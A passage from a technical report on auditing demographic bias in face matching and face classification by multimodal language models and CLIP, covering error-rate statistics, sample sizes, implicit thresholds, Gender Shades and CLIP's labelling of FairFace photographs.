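A model that ignored the photographs and answered at random would score every group's impostor pairs alike, so the groups would have equal FMRs and a Gini coefficient near zero. This is how Öztürk and colleagues explain why weak models appear fair. But a weak model can still give one group higher scores than another. Ovis1.5 was nearly as inaccurate as Qwen2-VL-2B, yet its coefficient of 0.148 was the third highest.

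How the models rank on demographic gaps also depends on the measure. At the EER threshold, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference between group FMRs (2 percentage points), partly because its FMRs were low overall, but its Gini coefficient was higher than Qwen2-VL-2B's. Reporting the false non-match rate (FNMR) beside every gap, as Howard and colleagues do when they plot GARBE, would have made the weak models immediately obvious.

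### How many pairs the test needed

If the African group's true FMR were 0.1%, its 670 comparisons would produce an expected 0.67 false matches if all of them were impostor pairs. The expected number is lower because some of the 670 are genuine pairs. Öztürk and colleagues say that roughly half of the benchmark's comparisons are genuine, which would leave about 5,000 impostor pairs in the sample. Removing the 2,750 that pair people of different ethnicities would leave about 2,250 for all four groups combined.

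By the rule of thumb given earlier (the rule of three), if 670 independent impostor pairs produced no false matches, the true FMR could still be as high as 3 ÷ 670, or about 0.45%. Confirming NIST's rate of 0.00003 would take 100,000 impostor pairs without an error, about 150 times the African group's genuine and impostor comparisons combined.

Official limits for identity checks are less strict, but still too strict to test on a small dataset. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, reports that NIST's digital identity guidelines allow an FMR of at most 0.01%, which takes 30,000 error-free impostor pairs per group to confirm. Marshalkin, who works for the identity verification company Sumsub, drew no conclusions at that setting from tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild, because fewer than one false match would be expected among its 3,000 impostor pairs.

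Under the same guidelines, no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. Checking this takes far more data than checking the limit itself. The relative standard error of a count of k errors is about 1 ÷ √k, so an auditor needs about 64 false matches in a group to measure its rate to within 25% at two standard errors. At an FMR of 0.01%, that requires about 640,000 impostor pairs per group.

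These figures assume independent pairs, but the same people usually appear in many pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five images each. Three of the six confidence interval methods they compared could have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse.

The simplest textbook interval also fails when a group has no errors, because its width is then zero, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which still work when error rates are near zero, with the variance adjusted for pairs that share people. Without that adjustment, a 95% Wilson interval for no errors in 670 pairs extends from 0 to 0.57%. Öztürk and colleagues' tables include no intervals.

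### The cost of more pairs

The 10,000 comparisons took about 20 days per model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, 100,000 impostor comparisons for each of the four ethnic groups would take about 800 days per model.

Most of the computing, however, went into averaging. A template had about 20 images on average, so a typical comparison needed roughly 400 prompts. The whole test needed about 4 million, which ran at a little over two per second. At that speed, 400,000 pairs of single photographs would take about two days.

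IJB-C also has enough pairs. Sony and colleagues (2025) list 15.6 million impostor pairs and 19,557 genuine pairs in its full protocol, whereas Öztürk and colleagues describe an even split. The number of people may be more of a limit, because a group needs at least 448 members to form 100,000 pairs without pairing the same two people twice, and each member would then appear in hundreds of pairs.

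However, single photographs give the coarse scores that made strict thresholds unreachable. Using three images per template would be a compromise. Each comparison would then take nine prompts, and 400,000 comparisons would take about 18 days, slightly less than the published test took. Nine answers may be enough to produce a fine-grained score for some models but not others.

### Larger and newer models

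Öztürk and colleagues suggest testing models with more than 13 billion parameters. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues tested such models in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (August 2026), but did not compare demographic groups. They asked four open models to rate the similarity of 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild on a scale from 0 to 1. Half were impostor pairs.

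| Model | EER | FNMR at FMR 0.1% | FNMR at FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 1.30% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.52% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| Ovis2.6-30B | 2.99% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.29% | 34.1% | 63.6% |

The models look good by EER but much worse at the settings operators use. Estrada-Real and colleagues suspect that coarse scores partly explain this, since most answers came in steps of 0.05. They put Gemma's threshold for an FMR of 0.1% at 0.8745. The model would seldom give that score, so the threshold is probably interpolated between real scores, and an operator might not be able to set that error rate.

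Coarse scores can't fully explain the errors. When the researchers gave the scores of Gemma and Qwen to a third model, which mostly averaged them, the error curves became smoother and the FNMR at 0.1% fell to 5.2%. At 0.01% it was 22.0%, no better than Gemma alone. These models evidently give some pairs of strangers such high scores that finer scoring doesn't separate them from true matches.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also report that their best combination of models beat dedicated face matchers, whose EERs were about 5.6%. This comparison is doubtful. AdaFace, a dedicated matcher, missed 6.05% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1% and 6.13% at 0.01%. Such a small increase at the stricter threshold suggests that the software cropped the wrong face in some pictures, or failed in some other way before matching began. In Sony and colleagues' 2025 test on the same dataset, AdaFace missed less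 than 1% at an FMR of 0.01%. The photographs are also public, so the multimodal models may have been trained on them, as Estrada-Real and colleagues acknowledge.

The 2025 study also covered two commercial models, GPT-4o and Grok-4, both since superseded. It used 4,000 pairs from IJB-S, a surveillance dataset, chosen because AdaFace found them difficult:

| Model | Genuine pairs right | Impostor pairs right | Overall |
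|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4 | 91.3% | 25.9% | 58.6% |

Grok-4 accepted about three-quarters of the impostor pairs (photos of two different people) as matches, so its higher score on genuine pairs mostly reflects a tendency to label pairs as matches. The researchers had selected impostor pairs that AdaFace got wrong, so AdaFace scored zero on them.

On a broader sample from IJB-S, the gap was reversed, and a commercial face recognition system was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) tested 10,000 pairs and let the models answer "uncertain". Gemini got 95.9% of genuine pairs and 91.2% of impostor pairs right, even though the prompt included the scores and verdicts of dedicated face matchers. The commercial system, working alone, got 99.69% and 100%.

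Elobaid's is the only one of these tests on newer or commercial models that reports results by group. Gemini and Qwen 2.5 Omni were least accurate on Asian women, and Gemma 3n and Phi-4 on Indian women. But on IJB-C, most of the models had lower EERs for the East Asian and South Asian groups than for the Caucasian group. The two studies used different photographs and different measures, and accuracy on a mixture of genuine and impostor pairs doesn't separate false matches from false non-matches. Elobaid's prompts asked for a confidence with every answer, which could have served as a score, but the published comparison uses accuracy. Even with scores, 120 samples per group would have been too few to measure rare false matches.

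Small samples are common in this work. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on matching people by their forehead creases and reported an EER of 18.22%. The test used 450 impostor pairs and 50 genuine pairs, so each false match adds 0.22 percentage points to the FMR and each miss adds 2 points to the FNMR.

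### Whether a stated number is a usable score

All of this depends on the number a model gives when asked. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) applies the same approach to voices, asking models whether two recordings have the same speaker and using their confidence, from 0 to 100, as the score. Such a prompt has to make clear what the confidence refers to, because if a model reports 95% confidence that two people are different, the pair should get a low similarity score. Öztürk and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only how likely a match is.

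A model's score can be useful for matching faces without being an accurate probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, from discrimination, where right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. On a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, a model that always put the chance of a match at 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for matching. If it instead gave every impostor pair 60% and every genuine pair 70%, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 65% would make no errors.

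A more serious worry is that the model's stated confidence may have little to do with its comparison of the faces. Using tasks other than face matching, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the descriptions and reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before stating its confidence. In roughly two-thirds of cases, changing the description of the image barely altered the distribution of confidence scores. Training the model to be better calibrated made its confidence even less responsive.

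The low EERs on Labeled Faces in the Wild show that the models' face scores contain information about identity. But verification did not improve when Sony and colleagues (2025) combined scores from GPT-4o and Grok-4 with AdaFace's on 4,489 genuine and 20,000 impostor pairs, so the multimodal models' scores seem to have added nothing useful to AdaFace's.

The prompt can also change the answer. Öztürk and colleagues used one wording throughout and list this as a limitation. Sony and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 pairs, half of which AdaFace had got wrong. With a neutral question, GPT-4o classified all 200 correctly. It got 116 right when the prompt included AdaFace's score and verdict, and 150 when the prompt gave only a score from an unnamed system. Those prompts also added misleading evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much rewording alone would matter. An auditor could test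 this by repeating part of the test with several prompts and comparing the gaps between groups.

An auditor can compute a score from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, instead of asking the model for a number. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of eye scans, builds a continuous score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. On face pairs, a single prompt could give the fine-grained scores that strict thresholds need, without averaging over images. This works only if the auditor can see the probabilities, which developers of closed models may not reveal.

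Using answer probabilities as match scores may also work poorly with models that reason at length before answering. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate emotion in videos on a five-point scale. With reasoning switched on, all three reasoning models it examined, two of them versions of Gemini, put almost all the probability on one answer. Such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the probabilities are nearly as coarse as a plain "yes" or "no".

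## Yes-or-no answers and hidden thresholds on Racial Faces in the Wild

The Idiap Research Institute ran two tests of multimodal models on photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), and several models were in both. The models did best on Caucasian faces in the first test and on Asian faces in the second. The two tests required different kinds of answers.

In October 2025, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked 27 open models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether two photographs showed the same person. They could not test commercial models because of dataset licences. They ran eight of the models on RFW's 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs per group and reported accuracy, the share of pairs answered correctly. In March 2026, Öztürk and colleagues asked instead for a rating from 0 to 100 and reported each group's equal error rate (EER).

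The five models included in both RFW tests all had their highest accuracy on Caucasian pairs in 2025 and their lowest EER on Asian pairs in 2026. The table shows the results for two of them, in percent.

| Model | Measure | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes-or-no accuracy | 60.40 | 65.55 | 76.68 | 68.35 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | EER | 39.63 | 24.40 | 34.57 | 34.13 |
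| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 − EER | 60.37 | 75.60 | 65.43 | 65.87 |
| FaceLLM-8B | Yes-or-no accuracy | 66.00 | 66.78 | 68.82 | 66.02 |
| FaceLLM-8B | EER | 35.25 | 21.23 | 27.87 | 29.13 |
| FaceLLM-8B | 100 − EER | 64.75 | 78.77 | 72.13 | 70.87 |

The rows for 100 − EER make the two tests easier to compare. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, 100 − EER is the accuracy a group would have at its own EER threshold. Both models scored lowest on African pairs in both tests, although FaceLLM-8B's yes-or-no accuracy was practically the same for African and Indian pairs.

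### One threshold or four

The reversal probably occurs because the two measures use different thresholds. A yes-or-no model presumably applies one implicit threshold to every group, whereas the EER uses a separate threshold for each group. A group whose scores are all high can therefore have a low EER but poor yes-or-no accuracy.

In an invented example, two groups have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group F, impostor pairs average 1 and genuine pairs average 3. In group G, the averages are 0 and 1.5. The model answers "yes" when a pair scores 0.75 or above.

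| Group | EER at own threshold | FMR at 0.75 | FNMR at 0.75 | Accuracy at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 15.9% | 59.9% | 1.2% | 69.4% |
| G | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 77.3% |

The model separates genuine pairs from impostor pairs better in group F, but its accuracy is higher in group G because the threshold happens to suit G better. With a threshold of 2, accuracy would be 84.1% for F and 64.3% for G.

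FaceLLM-8B shows some evidence of such shifts. Öztürk and colleagues also measured each group's false match rate (FMR) on RFW at a single shared threshold, the one that gives the model's overall EER. The highest group FMR was 0.478 above the lowest and 4.76 times as high, so the lowest was about 13% (0.478 ÷ 3.76) and the highest about 61%. The study's other two summary measures imply that the remaining two groups had rates of about 25% each.

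The study doesn't name the group at 61%. If it was the Asian group, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that group's false non-match rate (FNMR) would be about 3% and its accuracy about 68%, close to the 66.8% in the yes-or-no test. But if it was the African group, Asian accuracy at the shared threshold would still be about 78%, and the reversal would need another explanation.

The explanation only partly fits Qwen2-VL-7B. A shared threshold could lower its accuracy on Asian pairs from 75.6% to 65.6%, but could not easily raise its accuracy on Caucasian pairs from 65.4% to 76.7%. If the scores for matching and non-matching pairs form bell curves of equal width, a group's EER threshold is already its most accurate one.

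Coarse ratings may account for some of the rise. At the threshold for Qwen2-VL-7B's overall EER of 34.4%, the group FMRs ran only from about 8% to 25%, so the overall FMR must have been below the EER. The model evidently gave too few distinct ratings for any threshold to balance false matches and false non-matches. The point at which it switches from "no" to "yes" may fall between two ratings and separate matching from non-matching Caucasian pairs better.

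This comparison is inferred from the two studies' published tables. Neither study makes it, and the tests differed in other ways. The 2025 test used cropped faces from InsightFace, a face recognition code library, while the 2026 study doesn't mention cropping in its description of RFW. The 2026 study also averaged ratings over a mean of 3.6 photographs per person. Different thresholds are therefore a likely but unproven cause of the reversal. A researcher could check this by asking one model both questions about the same pairs and counting both types of error for each group.

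Dedicated face matchers show a similar conflict between measures. Linghu and colleagues trained a standard matcher in two sizes and tested both on RFW. The larger version looked fairer when each group had its own threshold, because the standard deviation of accuracy across groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67 percentage points. It looked less fair when all groups shared one threshold, because the Gini coefficient for false matches rose from 0.64 to 0.88.

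However, the shared-threshold result seems to be based on very few errors. Every Gini coefficient the paper reports for false matches on RFW is within 0.001 of a value that 11 false matches could produce if they were split among four groups of equal size. For example, a split of 0, 1, 4 and 6 gives 0.64, and a split of 0, 0, 2 and 9 gives 0.88.

### What one accuracy figure hides

On a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs:

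Accuracy = 1 − (FMR + FNMR) ÷ 2

Very different models can therefore have the same accuracy:

| Behaviour | FMR | FNMR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Seldom answers "yes" | 5% | 63% | 66% |
| Makes both errors equally | 34% | 34% | 66% |
| Often answers "yes" | 63% | 5% | 66% |

If used at a border gate, the model in the third row would reject most honest travellers, and the model in the last row would accept most impostors who resemble the passport holder.

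Nearly equal accuracies across groups can also hide many false matches in one group and many false non-matches in another. FaceLLM-8B's yes-or-no accuracy was between 66.0% and 66.8% for three of the four groups. Its standard deviation across groups, 1.15 points, was the smallest of the eight models, making it the fairest by that measure. But in the 2026 test it had the largest gap in FMR of any model. Its similar accuracies could have hidden different errors, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel didn't publish the two errors separately.

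At least one model seems to have given the same answer to every pair. Nine of the 27 models averaged within half a point of 50% on the six datasets other than RFW, and one of them, LLaVA-v1.5-7b, scored exactly 50.00% on all six. A model that guessed at random would get exactly half of 6,000 pairs right about once in 100 tries, and would do so on all six datasets about once in a trillion. Either LLaVA-v1.5-7b gave the same answer every time or the scoring software read its answers that way. The accuracy figures don't show whether that answer was "yes" or "no".

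Implicit thresholds also make the comparison with dedicated matchers uneven. A dedicated matcher averaged 98.4% on RFW, but researchers normally tune such a system's threshold before calculating accuracy, and nobody tuned thresholds for the multimodal models. With its best threshold, FaceLLM-8B might have reached about 79% on Asian pairs instead of 67%, but that is still far below the dedicated matcher's average.

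### Harder than chance

All eight models that Öztürk and colleagues scored did worse on RFW than on IJB-C, the benchmark described in the previous section. FaceLLM-8B's overall EER rose from 5.1% to 29.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of photographs per template, which averages about 20 in IJB-C and 3.6 in RFW. Averaging over fewer photographs also makes the scores coarser, and three models had no threshold on RFW that gave an FMR of even 10%.

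The difficulty of RFW's pairs probably matters too, since the dataset deliberately includes strangers who look alike and photos of the same person that look different. A model that judges by general appearance could do worse than chance on such pairs. On African faces, Ovis1.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B did perform worse than chance, with EERs of 52.8% and 53.3%.

A test on animals shows the effect more clearly. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 open models could tell if two photographs showed the same individual animal, such as a particular leopard or whale shark. The hardest pairs showed either different animals that looked alike or the same animal in two photographs that looked different. Seventeen of the 18 models scored below 50%.

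A model with an accuracy slightly above 50% on RFW may therefore be using appearance quite well, because appearance is more misleading in RFW than in ordinary pairs. The model can also appear to perform worse on a group because the selection software found harder pairs for that group.

### Separating ability from the threshold

Rayeed and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer shows a model's performance at only one threshold. To separate ability from a leaning towards "yes" or "no", they use two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain judgments:

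- Separation, d′ = z(1 − FNMR) − z(FMR)
- Leaning, c = −½ × [z(1 − FNMR) + z(FMR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.7%) is about 2. A negative c means the model leans towards "yes".

For group F at the threshold of 0.75, the model answers "yes" to 98.8% of genuine pairs and 59.9% of impostor pairs. The z values of these rates are 2.25 and 0.25, so d′ is 2 and c is −1.25. For group G the z values are 0.75 and −0.75, so d′ is 1.5 and c is 0. An auditor with only the yes-or-no answers could therefore tell that the model separates F's pairs better than G's, and that F's lower accuracy comes from the threshold.

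This needs only a count of the two errors in each group, with no new data from the model. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not. It also fails if a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. Rayeed and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a "yes" to each count and one to each total. With this correction, a model that answered "yes" to all 6,000 pairs in an RFW group would have a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.6.

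### Changing the wording

An auditor can also check how much the implicit threshold depends on the question. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied signal detection theory to language models' judgments of texts. Changing the prompt's stated base rate for one answer reliably shifted c in all 14 usable comparisons, but d′ in only three. Swapping the order of the answer options changed c by an average of 0.78 and d′ by only 0.16. The threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

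A shift of 0.78 would greatly change the error rates in a face test. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1 and no leaning toward yes or no, so its FMR and FNMR are both 30.9%. If new wording moves c to −0.78, the FMR nearly doubles to 61% and the FNMR falls to 10%. Accuracy drops only from 69.1% to 64.5%, so an auditor who looked at accuracy alone could easily mistake the shift for a slight loss of ability.

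Nobody seems to have measured such shifts on RFW, and results on texts may not carry over to faces. But models that take images are known to lean toward answering "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reduced this leaning by altering the models' internal processing. In some cases, a model had answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a normal scene, even though its own written explanation described the scene as unusual. After the alteration, it answered "no" and still described the scene as unusual.

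Useful variations for a face audit would include reversing "yes" and "no", asking whether the photographs show different people, and changing the order of the photographs. If the FMRs of all groups rise and fall together, the wording is probably moving a shared threshold. If the ranking of groups by d′ also changes, a shift in threshold alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Reading the probabilities behind the answer

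Where an auditor can see the word probabilities described in the previous section, the implicit threshold is no longer hidden. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* turns them into a score:

Score = log[p("yes") ÷ p("no")]

If the model always outputs the more probable of the two words, it switches from "no" to "yes" at a score of 0. The auditor can see how each group's scores are distributed around 0, try other thresholds and calculate both error rates at each. This can be better than asking the model for a rating. In the same paper, none of the voice models prompted for a confidence from 0 to 100 used more than 16 different values.

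A model treats each written form of "yes", such as one with a capital or attached punctuation, as a separate token. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) reads the probabilities of 15 variants of "yes" and 25 of "no" to detect morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces. An auditor who read only the lower-case forms could miss much of the probability and get a wrong score.

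An operator who has scores can also adjust them to reduce gaps between groups, which isn't possible with only "yes" and "no" answers. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) adjusted the scores of dedicated matchers so that one threshold gave groups more similar error rates. One version aligned the groups' impostor scores but made their genuine scores less alike.

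### Four models on Balanced Faces in the Wild

Elobaid's April 2026 test used pairs from Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). The prompt called for "True" or "False" plus a score from 0 to 1, but the paper reports only accuracy. It measures bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the eight groups defined by race and sex.

The table gives the results for three of the models in percent, with the spreads in percentage points. The fourth model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, averaged 70.5% and scored 58.0% on Asian women.

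| Group | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3n | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 80.1 | 69.3 | 66.0 |
| Asian men | 91.1 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Black women | 94.5 | 82.0 | 72.5 |
| Black men | 87.5 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Indian women | 87.9 | 64.2 | 55.0 |
| Indian men | 93.0 | 77.4 | 71.5 |
| White women | 91.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| White men | 94.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Average | 90.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| Observed spread | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
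| Chance spread, 200 pairs | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance spread, 120 pairs | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The last two rows are estimates of the spread that would appear if a model were equally accurate on every group. They depend on the number of pairs per group, which the paper seems to misreport. Elobaid gives 120 samples per group for image tasks, but accuracy on 120 pairs can change only in steps of 0.83 points, so Phi-4's 61.5% would be impossible. All eight of Phi-4's results are multiples of 0.5, which fits 200 pairs.

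Gemini's 80.1% isn't a multiple of 0.5, but 120 or fewer pairs couldn't produce it either. It would fit 157 correct answers out of 196, for example, if a few pairs were missing.

With k groups, n pairs in each and a true accuracy of p everywhere, the spread to expect from chance is roughly:

√[(1 − 1/k) × p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

For Gemini, the spread expected from chance alone is √(0.875 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.0 points. Chance would produce a spread as large as each of the three observed less than once in 20 tests, whether there were 120 or 200 pairs. The gaps are therefore probably real, but somewhat smaller than they look. Removing the chance part from Gemini's 4.5-point spread leaves √(4.5² − 2.0²), or about 4.0 points.

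The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but 200 pairs from a group of 100 people must include some people more than once. If a few people are unusually hard to recognize, chance could produce a wider spread than the calculation suggests.

Most of Gemini's spread comes from Asian women. The standard deviation is 4.5 points across all eight groups and 2.7 across the other seven, where chance alone would give 1.8. Readers can't tell from the 4.5 alone whether one group is served badly or all eight differ moderately.

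As in the IJB-C test, chance inflates the spread by race more than the spread by gender. This affects Elobaid's finding that every model varies more by race than by gender. Gemma's published spreads are 3.3 points for race and 3.0 for gender, but they are about equal after subtracting the part due to chance.

Qwen's accuracy on women and men differed by 0.1 points, which the paper describes as near-parity. But with about 800 pairs for each sex, its true accuracies could differ by about four points and still give this result.

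Accuracy again doesn't show which type of error Gemini made. If half of the pairs were genuine, its 19.9% error rate on Asian women would mean that its FMR and FNMR add up to 39.8%, but all of the errors could be false matches, or none. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) offers a hint from dedicated matchers, where a threshold set for an average of 1 false match in 10,000 gave Asian women 1 in 7,500. Gemini's scores from 0 to 1 could have shown whether its false match rate is also higher for Asian women.

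## CLIP and the sorting of faces into categories

Most of the tests described so far compare two photographs. Classification sorts a single photograph into a category such as "female" or "over 18". It involves no genuine or impostor pairs, so it has no false match rate (FMR) or false non-match rate (FNMR) in the strict sense. An auditor instead counts how often the model puts each group's photographs in the wrong category.

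Even with only two categories, a system that answers "male" more readily mislabels more women and fewer men. With more categories, the error rates also depend on which categories are listed, and users of multimodal models write that list themselves.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face classification, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a face as female or male.

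Existing test sets had few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, the predecessor of IJB-C. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each person a Fitzpatrick skin type, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They judged each person's sex from name, title and appearance.

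The table shows the percentage of each group that the services mislabelled.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper's accuracy figures add up only if they are the share of each group's faces that the service labelled correctly. For Face++, 78.7% of women and 99.3% of men works out at 90.1% overall, and the paper gives 90.0%. The paper calls these figures "positive predictive value", but that term normally means the share of faces given a label that belong to that group, for example the share of faces labelled female that are women's.

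Most of the darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. To check whether the photographs caused the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately, because they were more uniform and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. The services still mislabelled between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and no more than 5.7% of any other group.

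Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, while IBM added a confidence score. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that each company must have chosen a threshold between "female" and "male" that customers could not adjust. Face++ and IBM mislabelled darker women about equally often, but the signal detection formulas from the previous section suggest different causes. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that balanced the errors on darker faces would have left Face++ mislabelling about 8% of both women and men, and IBM about 22%. On that assumption, much of Face++'s error came from a badly placed threshold, whereas IBM's software was poor at telling darker women and men apart.

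### The follow-up audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse than those three, mislabelling 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women respectively. Public naming probably pushed the first three companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so their progress can't be compared.

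IBM retested its software and reported a 3.5% error rate for darker women, while the auditors found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers above a 99% confidence threshold. In the first audit, the software's confidence scores were near 1 for lighter faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women. A 99% cutoff on such scores would exclude many darker women and few other people.

### A gender test cited against face recognition

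Grother and colleagues were right to object when writers cited Buolamwini and Gebru's paper as evidence about face recognition, which the two left to future work. But the confusion is understandable, because the paper's introduction discusses police face searches and the risk of false accusations.

Their practice of reporting results for combined categories does carry over to recognition. Microsoft's service mislabelled 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker people, but 20.8% of darker women, a rate that can't be worked out from the other two. NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory also combine categories, which is how the UK police test found the gap between black women and black men.

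Crossing categories such as skin tone and gender makes each group smaller. The South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Microsoft's service labelled them all correctly, but by the rule of three its true error rate for such women could be as high as 11%.

### How CLIP chooses a category

The services that *Gender Shades* audited had fixed categories. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, lets anyone make a classifier by typing a list of category names. It has two neural networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet so that an image and its text get similar embeddings.

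*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how it classifies an image:

1. The user writes a name for each category, usually in a sentence such as "A photo of a dog."
2. CLIP computes an embedding for each sentence and one for the image.
3. It measures the cosine similarity, s, between the image and each sentence, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction.
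4. It converts the similarities into probabilities and picks the category with the highest.

Probability of category i = exp(k × sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(k × sⱼ) over all categories j

Training sets the scale k, which cannot exceed 100. When k is 100, a category whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable.

The probabilities always add up to 100%, so every image gets a label even if none on the list fits. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a teapot is labeled as one or the other. A high probability therefore shows that a label fits better than the others on the list, but all of them, including that one, may fit badly.

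### OpenAI's test on FairFace

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, tested how CLIP would classify photographs of people when the available categories included insulting ones. They used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, whose race labels come from paid annotators. The categories were 14 combinations of race and sex, three terms related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human terms ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

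The table shows the percentage of each group that CLIP put in the crime-related and non-human categories.

| Group | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black people non-human labels almost twice as often as any other group, and it gave white people the most crime-related labels. It also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

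Children and teenagers had the worst results. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the list of categories was the cause, since it had none for children, so they repeated the test with "child" added. The next table shows the combined percentages for the crime-related and non-human categories.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
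| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

With the original list, children aged 3 to 9 received these labels about twice as often as people in their twenties. After one category was added to the list, the same model, given the same photographs, assigned these labels to the children less than a third as often as to people in their twenties.

### How one more name moves the threshold

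A hypothetical example shows why this happens. Each score is a similarity multiplied by 100. The scores for "criminal" follow the same bell curve for adults and children, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the scores for "man" and "woman" is 21 for every adult but only 20.5 for every child, because neither word fits a child as well.

The model labels someone "criminal" only if that name scores higher than every other name on the list, so the highest score among the other names acts as a threshold. The list could also include "child", which scores 21 on children and very low on adults, or "office worker", which scores 22 on adults and very low on children.

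| List | Threshold, adults | Threshold, children | Adults labelled "criminal" | Children labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man", "woman", "criminal" | 21 | 20.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| With "child" | 21 | 21 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| With "office worker" | 22 | 20.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| With both | 22 | 21 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Adding the category "child" removes the gap, while adding "office worker" widens it from twofold to nearly fourteenfold. In face matching, an operator normally applies one threshold to everyone. Adding a category name to CLIP has the same effect as raising the threshold only for the people that name fits.

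Adding a category to the list can never increase the share of people labelled "criminal", because CLIP assigns that label only when it matches the image better than every other label on the list. A low rate may therefore reflect a long list instead of a harmless model, so an auditor should publish the full list with the results.

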